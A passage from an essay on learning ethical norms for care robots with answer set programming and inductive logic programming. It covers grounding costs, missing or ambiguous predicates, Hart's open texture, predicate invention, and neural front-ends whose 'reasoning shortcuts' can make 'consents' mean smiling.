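A more radical method, body-decoupled grounding, grounds each condition of a rule separately and leaves the solver to check that the results are consistent with each other. The size of the ground program then depends on the largest number of arguments in any predicate instead of the number of variables. In the consent norm, the largest predicate is `consents`, with four arguments, so the exponent falls from five to four if the norm is a constraint that only rules out plans. But learned rules usually derive a conclusion, and the solver then also has to check what supports it. By Beiser and colleagues'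 formula for programs without circular definitions, the exponent for the consent norm could then be as high as seven (three for the head and four for the largest condition), so the method would probably make this norm harder to ground.

Hybrid grounding uses body-decoupled grounding only for some rules. Beiser and colleagues' program newground3 selects these rules automatically by estimating the size of the result under both standard and body-decoupled grounding. The choice depends on the data as well as the rule. For a rule that forbids triangles in a network of 100 points joined in a line, a standard grounder produces no instances because the line contains no triangles, while body-decoupled grounding produces about 10,000.

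Lazy grounding creates an instance only when the solver's current partial answer requires it. A system called ProASP instead compiles constraints into code that checks them during the search, which avoids grounding them. Beiser and colleagues compared all these methods on tasks that are hard to ground, most of them about dense random networks. Each system had 30 minutes and 10 GB of memory per task.

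| System | Method | Tasks solved, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| gringo | Standard | 149 |
| I-DLV | Standard, with automatic splitting | 158 |
| Alpha | Lazy grounding | 147 |
| newground3 with I-DLV | Hybrid grounding | 288 |
| ProASP | Compiled constraints | 389 |

These were the tasks ProASP could run, half of the full set of 1,000. On the full set, newground3 raised I-DLV's total from 281 to 710. ProASP's restricted language is a serious limitation, since it could run only 320 of another 8,509 tasks, in which the search was the hard part. On tasks of that second type, Alpha solved only 183 of the 1,640 it could run, while gringo with Clingo's usual solver solved 1,255.

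Quantities such as doses and distances need different treatment because a real-valued variable has infinitely many possible values. The program from *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* requires a finite grounding, so it cannot reason about continuous values. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (Dhakal and Lierler, 2026) presents a solver that passes conditions on integers and real numbers to separate arithmetic software. The solver still grounds the rest of the logic program, and it uses rules written by people rather than learning its own.

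### Tests on cabinets and household robots

The most thorough recent tests of the grounding bottleneck don't involve norms, but they show how large a problem current solvers can handle. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (Semmelrock and Friedrich, 2026) tests solvers on a puzzle that Siemens devised as a simple stand-in for the design of electronic systems. Each person owns ten things. The solver has to place the things in cabinets and the cabinets in rooms, with at most five things to a cabinet and four cabinets to a room, and no cabinet or room may hold more than one person's things. Semmelrock and Friedrich added five people at a time until a solver could no longer find a first solution within an hour on a machine with 32 GB of memory.

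They also tried a more favourable set-up, in which the solver received a few people at a time and kept its earlier placements.

| System | Most things placed, all at once | Most things placed, in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Clingo | 400 | 2,850 |
| Clingo with constraint-aware guessing | – | 6,200 |
| ProASP | 350 | 5,900 |
| Alpha, with hints written for this puzzle | about 2,100 | – |
| newground, a forerunner of newground3 | 50 | 400 |

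A real system may have 30,000 modules. Semmelrock and Friedrich estimate from the growth they measured that the standard approach would need more than five exabytes and more than 10,000 years for a system that size.

One constraint in the puzzle requires things with higher numbers to go into cabinets with higher numbers. It has four variables, two for cabinets and two for things, so with 400 things and 80 cabinets, this constraint alone can have about 250 million instances. None can be dropped in advance, because the solver may put any thing in any cabinet. Semmelrock and Friedrich developed constraint-aware guessing, which leaves out choices that clash with earlier placements. With 2,100 things, it shrank the ground program in the last batch by 99.6%. Even then, grounding took about 94% of the running time and solving 1.5%.

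Working in batches requires that early choices never have to be undone. Semmelrock and Friedrich assume this deliberately, to give the solvers the best possible chance, and say that it holds for many practical configuration problems. The assumption is riskier for norms. If a robot lends out the only wheelchair at nine, which no rule forbids, it may be unable to keep a promise to another resident at noon.

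The other test, from August 2025, is closer to robotics. In *Diminution*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) remark that an ASP planner for a household robot would usually fail with only a few hundred objects, because grounding takes too long. They therefore ground the program over a selection of the objects. For household chores, a language model drafts the outline of a plan, and the planner keeps the objects connected with it. For a warehouse, they select locations in line with shelves and other relevant items. The table shows their averages with Clingo, first for all objects and then for the selection.

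| Task | Grounding time | Size of ground program | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 144 s → 14 s | 464 MB → 40 MB | 62% → 5% |
| Warehouse robots | 57 s → 2.3 s | 538 MB → 5.8 MB | 41% → 5% |
| Robot finding a path in a grid | 183 s → 42 s | 187 MB → 108 MB | 11% → 0% |
| Round trip through a network | 69 s → 1.1 s | 759 MB → 7.4 MB | 0% → 0% |
| Matching couples | 36 s → 0.2 s | 403 MB → 1.8 MB | 0% → 0% |

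The table counts planning runs that timed out only up to their last completed step, so grounding over all objects probably takes more computation than it shows. But Yang and colleagues built the test problems so that each selection still allowed at least one solution. The results therefore don't show how often a selection would have made a solvable problem unsolvable.

A poor selection can also produce wrong answers. Yang and colleagues give the example of colouring a map with three colours when one region is missing from the program. The solver may use all three colours on the missing region's neighbours, leaving none for the region itself. They prove that checking a selection for this kind of fault is coNP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

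Leaving an object out of the planning problem can remove a prohibition. Suppose a resident's daughter decides for him, and the planner leaves her out because she plays no part in fetching a book. The consent norm then has no instance for any of his belongings, so the robot may give them to anybody. If she were included but had not consented, the norm would count against the handover. Anyone who selects objects for a planner would therefore have to keep all those that the norms depend on, as well as those that the task needs.

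### Rule learning without full grounding

The second premise holds only if checking a rule requires grounding it. This is true of ILASP, FastLAS and the other learners that rely on an ASP solver, but not of Popper, which tests its hypotheses in Prolog. Prolog starts from a query and looks up only the facts needed to answer it. To judge one handover, it would look up the object's owner, the person who decides for the owner, and that person's consent, but nothing about the other 199 objects in the home.

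Cropper and Morel report that Popper scales better than ILASP3 with the number of objects, and that it can learn rules about lists, numbers and other infinite domains. Although Popper uses Clingo to generate hypotheses, the ground program in that step describes which predicates and variables a rule may contain, so it doesn't grow with the number of residents. However, Popper lacks "not", so it could learn the consent norm only if somebody supplied a predicate for the absence of consent.

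The premise does not hold for rule learning in general, and whether it holds for ASP-based learners depends on the cases. A teacher who labels past conduct usually describes what happened, so most conditions are already known to be true or false and the ground program stays small. The machine-ethics systems surveyed earlier each learned from a handful of short cases and stayed far below the limit. Replacing variables with objects becomes a serious problem when cases run over many time steps, when norms connect several people, or when the program has to learn concepts that its other rules use. Codes of conduct for hospitals would probably involve all of these, and nobody has yet measured how a learner performs on such norms.

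### Judging an act and planning a day

A robot can use learned norms with little computation even if learning them took a lot. Learning happens once and can run overnight on a large computer. The learner then discards the thousands of candidate rules and keeps only the norms.

Given the facts about the owner and the decider, the robot needs only one instance of the consent norm to judge a proposed handover. It could make that judgment in Prolog or ASP. Prolog has its own form of "not", so a team could learn norms with exceptions in ILASP and run them in Prolog, provided no rule depends on its own negation through other rules.

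Planning is harder because future actions are not yet decided and the robot may have only seconds to plan. The household planner that Yang and colleagues tested spent an average of 14 seconds on grounding, even with only a selection of objects. That may be acceptable before an afternoon of chores, but not while a resident is waiting for an answer.

It takes less computation to let the robot plan by some other method and then check the finished plan against the norms. Checking a plan with one handover in each of 100 steps requires at most 100 instances of the consent norm, because the plan already specifies the objects, recipients and times. If the plan violates a norm, the robot has to find another, and a planner that ignores the norms may need many attempts to find one that complies.

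## The predicates that people supply by hand

The care robot's consent norm depends on the predicates `owns`, `decides_for` and `consents`, which somebody had to supply before any program could learn or apply the norm. The sceptic's third premise is that people must do this for every domain. Cropper and colleagues describe over-reliance on hand-crafted background knowledge as a common criticism of inductive logic programming (ILP), and they agree that suitable knowledge can be difficult and expensive to obtain. FastLAS and Popper search more quickly through the rules that a vocabulary allows, but they do not solve this problem, because the norm a hospital needs may not be among those rules.

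### Choosing, defining and deciding

A predicate can involve three separate jobs. Somebody chooses it by adding it to the list of predicates that learned rules may contain. Somebody may also define it by writing rules that derive it from other predicates. Finally, somebody or something has to decide whether it holds in each case, which is called symbol grounding.

A hospital might choose the predicate `minor`, define it as being under 18, and use its patient database to determine who is one. Pain is hard to define in terms of simpler facts, but a nurse can usually tell whether a patient is in pain. A program can use such a predicate without a definition, as long as the facts given for each case include whether it holds. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) calls a predicate extensional if it never appears in the head of a rule.

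The customer-service chatbot's three moral predicates were all extensional, because a person supplied them as facts with each case. Four of the six answers that Dyoub and colleagues used have no wording and appear only as `xxx`, `www`, `rrr` and `sss`, with facts such as `exploitEmotions(www)` attached. The learner did not need the wording because a person had already made most of the moral judgement.

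In their paper on customer-service employees, Dyoub and colleagues criticise an earlier approach to machine ethics because a person tells the program whether a killing is intentional, which leaves out the reasoning about what makes a killing intentional. Their own system learns that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is irrelevant, but it too is told, in the facts of each case, which slogans are sensitive and which are relevant.

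The choice of predicates also settles moral questions, though less visibly. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives an example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out which details matter, such as which hand removes the hat or whether the hat goes under the seat. Hart says the child relies on common sense and on knowing what adults think important. A rule learner relies on its language bias instead. If the bias contains no predicate for hands, no learned rule can depend on which hand the father used, so whoever wrote the bias decided that the hand doesn't matter before the learner saw any examples.

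### Two letters, one description

A missing predicate can make a norm impossible to learn, however good the search. Suppose a care robot reads residents' letters aloud. Ada has agreed that it may read hers to Carl, and the teacher labels this acceptable. Ben has not agreed that it may read his to Dora, and the teacher labels this forbidden. The vocabulary has predicates for letters, owners and reading aloud, but none for consent:

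```
Case 1: letter(l1). owns(ada,l1). reads_aloud(l1,carl).
Case 2: letter(l2). owns(ben,l2). reads_aloud(l2,dora).
```

If one replaces Ada with Ben, Carl with Dora and the first letter with the second, the first description turns into the second. No rule over these predicates can separate the cases. To put this generally, let D₁ and D₂ be the facts of two cases, and v₁ and v₂ the statements that the act in each is forbidden. Suppose that a one-to-one renaming of people and things turns D₁ into D₂ and v₁ into v₂, and that neither the background knowledge B nor the hypothesis H mentions any of them by name. Then

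B ∪ H ∪ D₁ ⊨ v₁ if and only if B ∪ H ∪ D₂ ⊨ v₂.

Applying the renaming to every line of a derivation of the first verdict gives a derivation of the second, because the rules in B and H contain no names and so stay the same. The reverse renaming proves the other direction. The result also holds for rules with "not", because the renaming turns every answer set of the first program into an answer set of the second. No hypothesis can therefore fit both labels, since it would have to yield one verdict and not the other.

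The restriction on names matters because a rule that forbids reading letter `l2` to Dora would fit both cases, but it would only record a verdict and would not apply to any other letter.

The same reasoning applies to larger sets of cases. If 100 cases have this description and the owner agreed in 70 of them, every hypothesis without names gets at least 30 wrong. As with the norm about sedated patients, a learner that tolerates mislabelled cases will usually treat the 30 violations as labelling errors and permit the robot to read anybody's letters to anybody.

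Once somebody adds a predicate for consent and records it in the cases, the norm is easy to express:

```
forbidden(L,P) :- letter(L), reads_aloud(L,P), owns(Q,L), P != Q,
                  not consents(Q,L,P).
```

Real vocabularies are larger, which can hide the gap. Suppose one predicate records whether the owner has opened the letter, and in the training cases only the owners who agreed had opened theirs. The learner can then adopt a rule that forbids reading unopened letters aloud. This rule fits every training case, but it would let the robot read out an opened letter from a resident's doctor whether or not the resident has agreed.

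Such accidents become more likely as the vocabulary grows. With 20 irrelevant yes-or-no predicates, each true half the time and independent of the others, two cases agree on all 20 about once in a million. A hundred cases form 4,950 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches is about 0.5%. GenEth, which prompts an ethicist for a new feature when identical cases get opposite verdicts, would almost never do so. A larger vocabulary is therefore less likely to lack a needed predicate, but it also makes a missing one harder to notice.

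### Words that leave cases open

Adding `consents` works because people can usually agree on whether somebody consented. Other norms depend on words such as "misleading", "reasonable" or "private", and it is much harder to say when these predicates hold.

"Misleading" is evaluative, since calling a statement misleading criticises it as well as describing it. Philosophers call words used to do both "thick terms". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "selfish". To call an act selfish is to evaluate it as bad, but the word applies only if the agent gives herself a certain priority over others.

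"Private" and "reasonable" also have what Hart calls open texture, which means they are clear in familiar cases and unsettled in cases nobody foresaw. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The rule's makers wanted a quiet park and never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in such toys. They could not foresee every case, so they had not decided what they wanted in each. A sharper definition of "vehicle" would settle the toy car's case in advance, but it would do so "in the dark", as Hart puts it, before anyone had weighed those aims.

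Hart also describes a world without this problem, where the number of features is finite and people know all of them and every way they can combine, so they can fix each answer in advance. A rule learner's vocabulary creates a world much like this. With 200 one-argument predicates, the number of possible descriptions of a single act is finite, at 2²⁰⁰, and a set of learned rules gives a result for each. The rules give a result for the toy car too, but only after somebody has recorded whether it is a vehicle, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice.

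The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even the clear cases were less clear than Hart supposed. Schauer (2008) recounts in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller imagined a truck "in perfect working order" as a memorial in the park. People would ordinarily call it a vehicle, but Fuller argued that nobody could know whether the rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose. A learner could add an exception for memorials if somebody labelled such a case and supplied the predicate, but the next unforeseen case might need another predicate.

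Hart still thought rules work well where few circumstances change people's view of an act. Killing is his main example, because its exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to identify. Reasonable care depends on many more circumstances. Stopping to look and listen for traffic is little trouble for a driver, unless he is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. The law leaves individuals to weigh such circumstances, and courts correct them afterwards. Where the courts' decisions count as precedents, they gradually make the standard more specific.

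A learner that revises its rules after each labelled case works in a similar way. Open texture is therefore a stronger objection to fixing a definition in advance than to learning one over time. But unlike a court, which can mention any feature of a case it considers relevant, a learner can use only the predicates on its list.

### Whether a definition exists

Hart's argument is about cases that nobody anticipated. In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) makes the more radical claim that nobody can fully write down a mature moral outlook as rules. His example is kindness. A kind person is sensitive to other people's feelings, but sparing somebody's feelings is sometimes wrong, for instance when another person's rights matter more. Genuine kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness and, McDowell argues, all the other virtues. If so, a definition of the predicate `kind`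 would have to draw on much of the rest of ethics as well as facts about feelings.

McDowell adds that however careful a moral code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong, even to someone who has not changed their mind. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they assume that anyone who acts consistently must be following a formula. He challenges this assumption with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who is told to keep adding 2 and who, after 1,000, writes 1,004 and 1,008. Everything the man wrote up to 1,000 fitted the instruction, so his earlier answers did not prove that some inner mechanism would produce the right next step.

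Computers still add 2 reliably, so the example alone does not show that a program must fail at kindness. The argument depends more on the claim about moral codes, which McDowell supports mainly by appealing to what an unprejudiced reader would find plausible.

In 1981 he made an argument that bears more directly on predicates. Even if two acts can differ morally only when they also differ in some non-moral way, the acts people rightly call cruel may have nothing in common that can be stated in non-moral terms. Philosophers call this possible lack of a pattern shapelessness.

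Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature and points out that McDowell claimed only that nothing rules it out. It also argues that shapelessness would not be special to ethics, since many other terms may lack a pattern in the same sense, perhaps including psychological ones such as "pain" and "belief". The paper aims to show that shapelessness has few consequences for moral philosophy. But if psychological terms are also shapeless, rule learning becomes harder, because `in_pain` might be as hard to define as `cruel`.

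In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend the view that moral verdicts follow patterns in descriptive facts. They point out that these facts strongly influence our verdicts. Breaking a promise may seem wrong until we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again once we learn that it caused many more deaths. They also argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be hard to explain if the examples had no pattern. The pattern may be complicated and may consist of alternatives, with some cruel acts sharing one feature and others another.

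Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, replies that people may not need a shared pattern. They may compare things with typical examples, which would explain why they recognise a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. They may also rely on defaults, such as "birds fly", and drop them for exceptions such as penguins. People also consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry, and Tsu considers "either jadeite or nephrite" too trivial to count as a pattern.

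It would be good enough for a program, though. Two rules with the same head express the alternatives, and answer set programming (ASP) was designed for defaults:

```
jade(X) :- jadeite(X).
jade(X) :- nephrite(X).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

Tsu's examples are therefore better objections to Jackson and colleagues than to rule learning. A learner's difficulty begins when the list of alternatives or exceptions is endless, as McDowell's argument about codes implies.

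The dispute can also be framed as a question of how many training cases a learner needs. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no predicates capture everything that makes an act cruel. They allow 2²⁰, or about a million, possible descriptions, and a list of the cruel ones is a finite definition. If the list has a pattern, a few rules can replace it, and a learner may find them from a modest number of cases, but if it has none, the learner would need a label for almost every description. Neither side of the philosophical debate measures where real moral words fall between these extremes.

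Developers can avoid the dispute by leaving `cruel` undefined and asking people to decide each case. This is compatible with McDowell's view that virtuous people can see what a situation requires even if they cannot state a rule for it. But the facts given to the rule learner then contain the moral judgement, as in the chatbot experiment.

### Predicates that a learner invents

Most ILP systems assume that the background knowledge they receive is sufficient, as Cropper and Dumančić point out. Others can create predicates of their own, which researchers call predicate invention. The usual example is learning what a grandparent is from facts about mothers and fathers. Without invention, the learner needs four rules, one for each combination of mother and father, with 12 literals in total if one counts the heads. With invention, it needs three rules and seven literals:

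```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

The learner has invented the concept of a parent. In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) call an invention necessary if no hypothesis in the learner's space fits the examples without it, and useful if it leads to a better hypothesis. The parent concept is useful because it makes the hypothesis shorter.

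Early learners struggled to invent predicates because it was unclear how many arguments a new predicate should have and in what order. One solution was to make the user supply rule templates. Another was to make the user specify the new predicate's arguments, which, Cropper and Morel remark, "rather defeats the point". Their system, POPPI, extends Popper and needs neither. It lets invented predicates appear in the heads and bodies of its candidate rules and infers the types of their arguments from how the rules use them. The number of invented predicates is at most one less than the maximum number of rules. In their experiments a hypothesis could have at most three rules and therefore at most two invented predicates, far fewer than a hospital's code might need.

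Inventing predicates can make a large difference. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) describes tasks about influence in networks, where one person affects another through a third. The learner invents a predicate, `reach2`, for a chain of two links. Without invention, it failed on all but the simplest task. When it could invent predicates but lacked the separate arithmetic software it needed to find numerical thresholds, it found the right structure but predicted poorly.

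A language model can also propose the new predicates. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine types of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the models would not recognise the game. Cards became cars, suits became shapes and ranks became load numbers. The models saw five positive and two negative examples and suggested predicates, such as one for cars of the same shape. Prolog then ran each suggestion on some of the examples, and the model used the results to revise it. Finally, an older rule learner, Aleph, looked for the rule, and a trial succeeded only if it found the correct one.

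| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 concepts |
| With predicates from a language model | 58% |
| With the model criticising its own suggestions | 73% |
| With Prolog checking the suggestions | 80% |
| With Prolog, but no reuse of earlier inventions | 67% |

The percentages are averages over seven language models. Aleph alone did better when each card had a fixed position in the hand, with six of nine concepts. The representation therefore made a large difference even without invention.

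The result about the two letters applies to all of these systems. An invented predicate gets its meaning from rules in the hypothesis, and the proof covers any hypothesis that does not mention people or things by name, however many new predicates it contains. If `inv` holds for Ada's letter, it also holds for Ben's. Yu and colleagues' models could build "same shape" because every car's description included its shape. If the hands had differed only in whether a card was bent, no model could have built a predicate for that from shapes and load numbers.

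Invented predicates can also make learned norms harder to read. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a predicate without a meaningful name is hard to understand and reuse. A language model can supply a name, but the name may suggest more than the rule covers. If a rule concludes that an act is `respectful` whenever the robot has knocked and spoken quietly, a reader may assume that it covers far more than knocking and volume. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that in science, formal checks can show that a new predicate is consistent with stated premises but not that it matches a real regularity in nature.

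### Which jobs need people

Premise 3 does not hold for all predicates. A learner can invent and define helper predicates such as "parent", and predicates for ownership, age or consent that were written for a care home can work in a hospital with little change. But the basic predicates have to come from outside the learner, and people chose nearly all of them in the machine-ethics systems surveyed earlier.

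People usually choose and define a predicate once, but somebody or something has to decide in every new case whether it holds. The earlier bound gives about 11,000 cases for a hypothesis of 50 rules. If a person needs ten minutes to describe each case in predicates, the work takes about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year for one employee. A large hospital could afford that, but the workload is much harder to accept once the robot is working. If the robot considers 100 acts a day and each takes ten minutes to describe, somebody has to spend almost 17 hours a day describing them.

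Records can reduce this work, since a database may already contain residents' ages, their belongings and who decides for them. Further definitions help less, because every chain of definitions ends in predicates that the program cannot derive. If a developer defines a misleading statement as one likely to give the listener a false belief, something must still decide what the listener is likely to believe. Hart says that no legal rule can "step forward to claim its own instances", and the same is true of learned rules.

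The logic doesn't require a person to make these decisions, and a camera or a language model might make many of them. Unforeseen cases of open-textured words are an exception. If Hart is right, nobody has yet settled whether the toy car counts as a vehicle under the park's rule, so even a perfect detector would have no answer to find. Someone with authority over the park has to choose between letting children play with the car and keeping the park quiet.

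## Neural networks and language models as suppliers of predicates

A neural front-end is a neural network or language model that turns images, text or sensor data into facts for a rule learner. It could take over most of the work of describing a robot's cases in predicates. For example, it could turn video of a resident agreeing to something into a fact about consent.

Researchers have built front-ends in three ways. Some train a network to detect a fixed list of predicates, then learn the rules. Others train the network and learn the rules together, with labels only for the verdicts. The most recent systems have a language model draw up the list of predicates as well. The table shows who or what does each of the three jobs from the previous section.

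| Design | Choosing predicates | Defining them | Deciding whether they hold | Labels that people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained beforehand | People | People, where needed | Network | Predicates and verdicts |
| Perception and rules learned together | People | People, where needed | Network | Verdicts |
| Vocabulary from a language model | Language model | Nobody | Language model | Verdicts |

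The last design has nobody defining predicates because the language model states directly in each case whether they hold.

### A detector trained in advance

Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2023) built the best-known system of the first kind, FFNSL (feed-forward neural-symbolic learner). Its network is trained before rule learning begins and doesn't change afterwards. For each case, the network maps the raw input to a probability for every possible value of a predicate. FFNSL adds the most probable value to the case as a fact. It then passes the case to a rule learner such as ILASP or FastLAS, with a penalty for getting the case wrong that depends on the network's confidence.

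Suppose a robot asks residents whether it may read their letters aloud, and a neural network classifies their answers. The network classifies Ada's answer as yes with 95% confidence, and a teacher labels reading her letter acceptable. Ben says no, but the network classifies his answer as yes with 55% confidence, and the teacher labels reading his letter forbidden. The two cases now have the same description but opposite labels, so the learner must get one wrong. If the penalties for getting Ada's and Ben's cases wrong are 95 and 55, it will get Ben's wrong, which is the case with the false fact.

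Cunnington and colleagues tested FFNSL on tasks such as checking Sudoku grids made of handwritten digits and finding the winner of a round of cards. It learned more accurate rules from fewer examples than the tree-based and purely neural methods they compared it with. They also altered the images so that the network made mistakes, often with high confidence.

This design is weakest when the network is confidently wrong, because the penalty then discourages the learner from rejecting the false fact. A few scattered mistakes do little harm, since the correct cases outweigh them. But if the network regularly misrecognizes the slurred speech of residents who have had a stroke, the learner receives a consistent set of false cases and may learn a rule from them.

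The design also requires labelled examples of every predicate. These are easy to collect for playing cards, but for consent somebody would have to go through many recordings and mark who agreed to what. That is still much less work than describing every act by hand, because the labelling happens only once.

### Learning predicates from verdicts alone

Verdicts are easier to collect than labels for predicates. NSIL, which Cunnington, Law and colleagues presented in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (2023), needs only verdicts. It alternates between learning rules that connect the network's outputs to the verdicts and training the network as if those rules were right. It then uses the performance of the rules and the network to guide the next search for rules.

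NSIL relies on an existing system called NeurASP to train its network. Rader and Russo (2026) explain NeurASP in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, using pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. If the sum is 4, a solver lists the five pairs that fit, from 0 and 4 to 4 and 0. NeurASP uses the network's outputs to calculate the probability of each pair, then adjusts the network to increase the total probability of the five. Over many sums, the network learns to read individual digits without any digit labels.

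The same method works for a norm. Suppose a care home lets its robot photograph residents for the noticeboard only if they consent and are smiling:

```
permitted(P) :- consents(P), smiles(P).
```

A clip shows a resident whom the robot may not photograph. The network currently gives consent a probability of 0.6 and smiling 0.7. Three combinations fit the verdict: consent without a smile (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), a smile without consent (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28), and neither (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). Their total probability is 0.58. Training should raise this total and can do so by lowering the probability of either consent or smiling, but the verdict doesn't indicate which of the two is wrong.

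NSIL's developers tested it on arithmetic with images of digits and on an NP-complete problem about choosing sets, and reported state-of-the-art accuracy and data efficiency. Scaling is difficult because NeurASP has to list every combination that fits a label. In one of Rader and Russo's tasks, adding the values of four photographed playing cards, a label fits about 40,000 combinations on average. They estimate that the original NeurASP would have needed more than 100 days. Their version lists the combinations once for each distinct label instead of once for each example, and does the arithmetic in bulk. It took just under 18 hours. The trained network recognised 86% of the cards but got only 60% of the totals right, since one wrong card usually makes the total wrong.

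The rules in those tests were fixed. A system that also learns its rules has more work to do, because every change to the rules changes which combinations fit. Norms could add to that work, because a verdict that depends on 20 yes-or-no predicates may fit several hundred thousand of the roughly one million possible combinations.

Embed2Rule (Aspis, Albinhassan and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this problem. It builds on Embed2Sym, which first trains an ordinary network on the final labels and then sorts the network's internal representations into clusters. In the digit task, each cluster should correspond to one digit. Embed2Sym uses hand-written rules to work out which digit each cluster represents. Embed2Rule instead gives the clusters provisional labels and learns the rules.

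Clustering also has limits. Rader and Russo found that Embed2Sym worked with ten digits but produced no result within 24 hours for 52 cards. There are up to 52! (about 8 × 10⁶⁷) ways to match the cards to clusters. Embed2Sym could handle lists of 20 images, however, which NeurASP could not. Neither approach is clearly ready for a vocabulary of 200 predicates.

### When "consent" means "smiling"

Learning from verdicts alone also allows reasoning shortcuts, which are a more basic problem than speed. In a reasoning shortcut, a combined neural and symbolic system gets the right labels although its predicates do not mean what people intended. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes each for the other still stops every time it should. If the same network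 is used in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

The same confusion can occur with the photograph norm. The table shows a network that has learned to output `consents` when a resident smiles and `smiles` when a resident agrees.

| Resident in the clip | Facts from the network | Resulting verdict | Correct verdict |
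|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and smiles | `consents`, `smiles` | Permitted | Permitted |
| Agrees without smiling | `smiles` | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Refuses with a smile | `consents` | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Refuses without smiling | neither | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Because the verdicts are right in every possible situation, more clips with verdicts would never reveal the mistake. The home then adds a second norm that lets the robot enter a resident's room if the resident consents. A resident who is smiling at the television tells the robot to stay out, but the network outputs consent and the robot goes in. Anyone who asks why will be told that the resident agreed.

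This undermines the main reason for wanting explicit rules. A reader can check `permitted(P) :- consents(P), smiles(P)` and find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in what the words refer to.

The swap is one shortcut among many. A sufficiently flexible network could give any of the three forbidden descriptions to each of the three forbidden situations, so 3³ = 27 detectors produce perfect verdicts, but only one of them gets both predicates right in every situation. If the system learns the rule as well, `consents` can even stand for refusal, as long as the learned rule puts "not" in front of it. The number of detectors that give perfect verdicts under some rule then rises to 4 × 27 = 108. Eight of these, including the right one, differ only in the names of the predicates or in whether they are negated. Somebody could fix those by looking at a few clips and renaming the predicates,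 but renaming would not fix the other 100. Marconato and colleagues call these combined errors joint reasoning shortcuts, and report that they can vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

Rader and Russo measured an ordinary shortcut with their playing cards. In one task, each card was worth its rank multiplied by a number for its suit, and the label was the sum of two cards' values. The network got 98% of the sums right but recognised only 67% of the cards. For example, the 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth six, so confusing them doesn't change the sum. In a similar task where every card had a different value, the network got 97% of the sums and 98% of the cards right.

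If everybody who agreed in the training clips also smiled, and nobody else did, a network could learn to treat smiling as consent even from direct labels for consent. This mistake can look like a true shortcut from the outside, but more varied clips would fix it, while a true shortcut needs more than that.

The most direct remedy for a shortcut is to label some predicates, but this may not remove it. If people label only the clips of residents who refuse with a smile, a flexible network can get those right and the others wrong, and nine of the 27 detectors remain possible. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case people have to label every combination of predicates. A less laborious variant gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it classify new inputs by similarity to them. This works if instances of a concept look alike, which is true of traffic lights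 but doubtful for consent.

Training on a second norm can do more. Suppose people also give verdicts on whether the robot may enter the room of each resident in the clips. Only four detectors now fit both sets of verdicts, and all four identify consent correctly. They can be wrong only about whether residents who refuse are smiling, which neither norm depends on. The second norm has to be well chosen, because a rule about when to play music that again required both consent and a smile would remove no shortcuts.

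Methods that need no extra labels are weaker. One requires the network to reconstruct its input from the predicates, which stops it from merging two concepts but not from swapping them. Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them, including labels for the predicates, on real driving images, and none removed every shortcut. When the system also learns its rules, labels and additional tasks help less, and nobody knows whether stronger remedies exist.

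Finding out where the shortcuts are is easier. Before anyone trains a network, one program can estimate how many shortcuts a task allows. Another method, bears, trains five to ten networks in a way that favours differences between them. If the networks give the same verdicts but differ on whether a resident consented, the verdicts have not settled what `consents` means, and people can focus their labelling on that predicate. This is probably the most practical approach for a care home, where mistaking a smile for consent does far more harm than most other errors.

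### A vocabulary written by a language model

A language model's training text contains the word "consent" in many more contexts than a set of verdicts could provide. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to work partly like labels for predicates, although they also cite evidence that these models misidentify some basic visual concepts. The training might also help a model choose predicates, a task the first two designs leave to people. ALBI's language model searched for rules within a given vocabulary, whereas the systems below use a model to prepare the search.

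Yang, Wu and Yue (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, use a language model in three roles. An Actor reads a small sample of the texts and proposes predicates, their types and limits on rule length. A Critic looks for missing, redundant or irrelevant predicates, while a program checks the syntax. The Actor revises the proposal up to five times. A Translator then turns every text into facts, and MAXSYNTH, a rule learner from the same line of work as Popper, searches for the rules with the lowest combined count of literals and errors.

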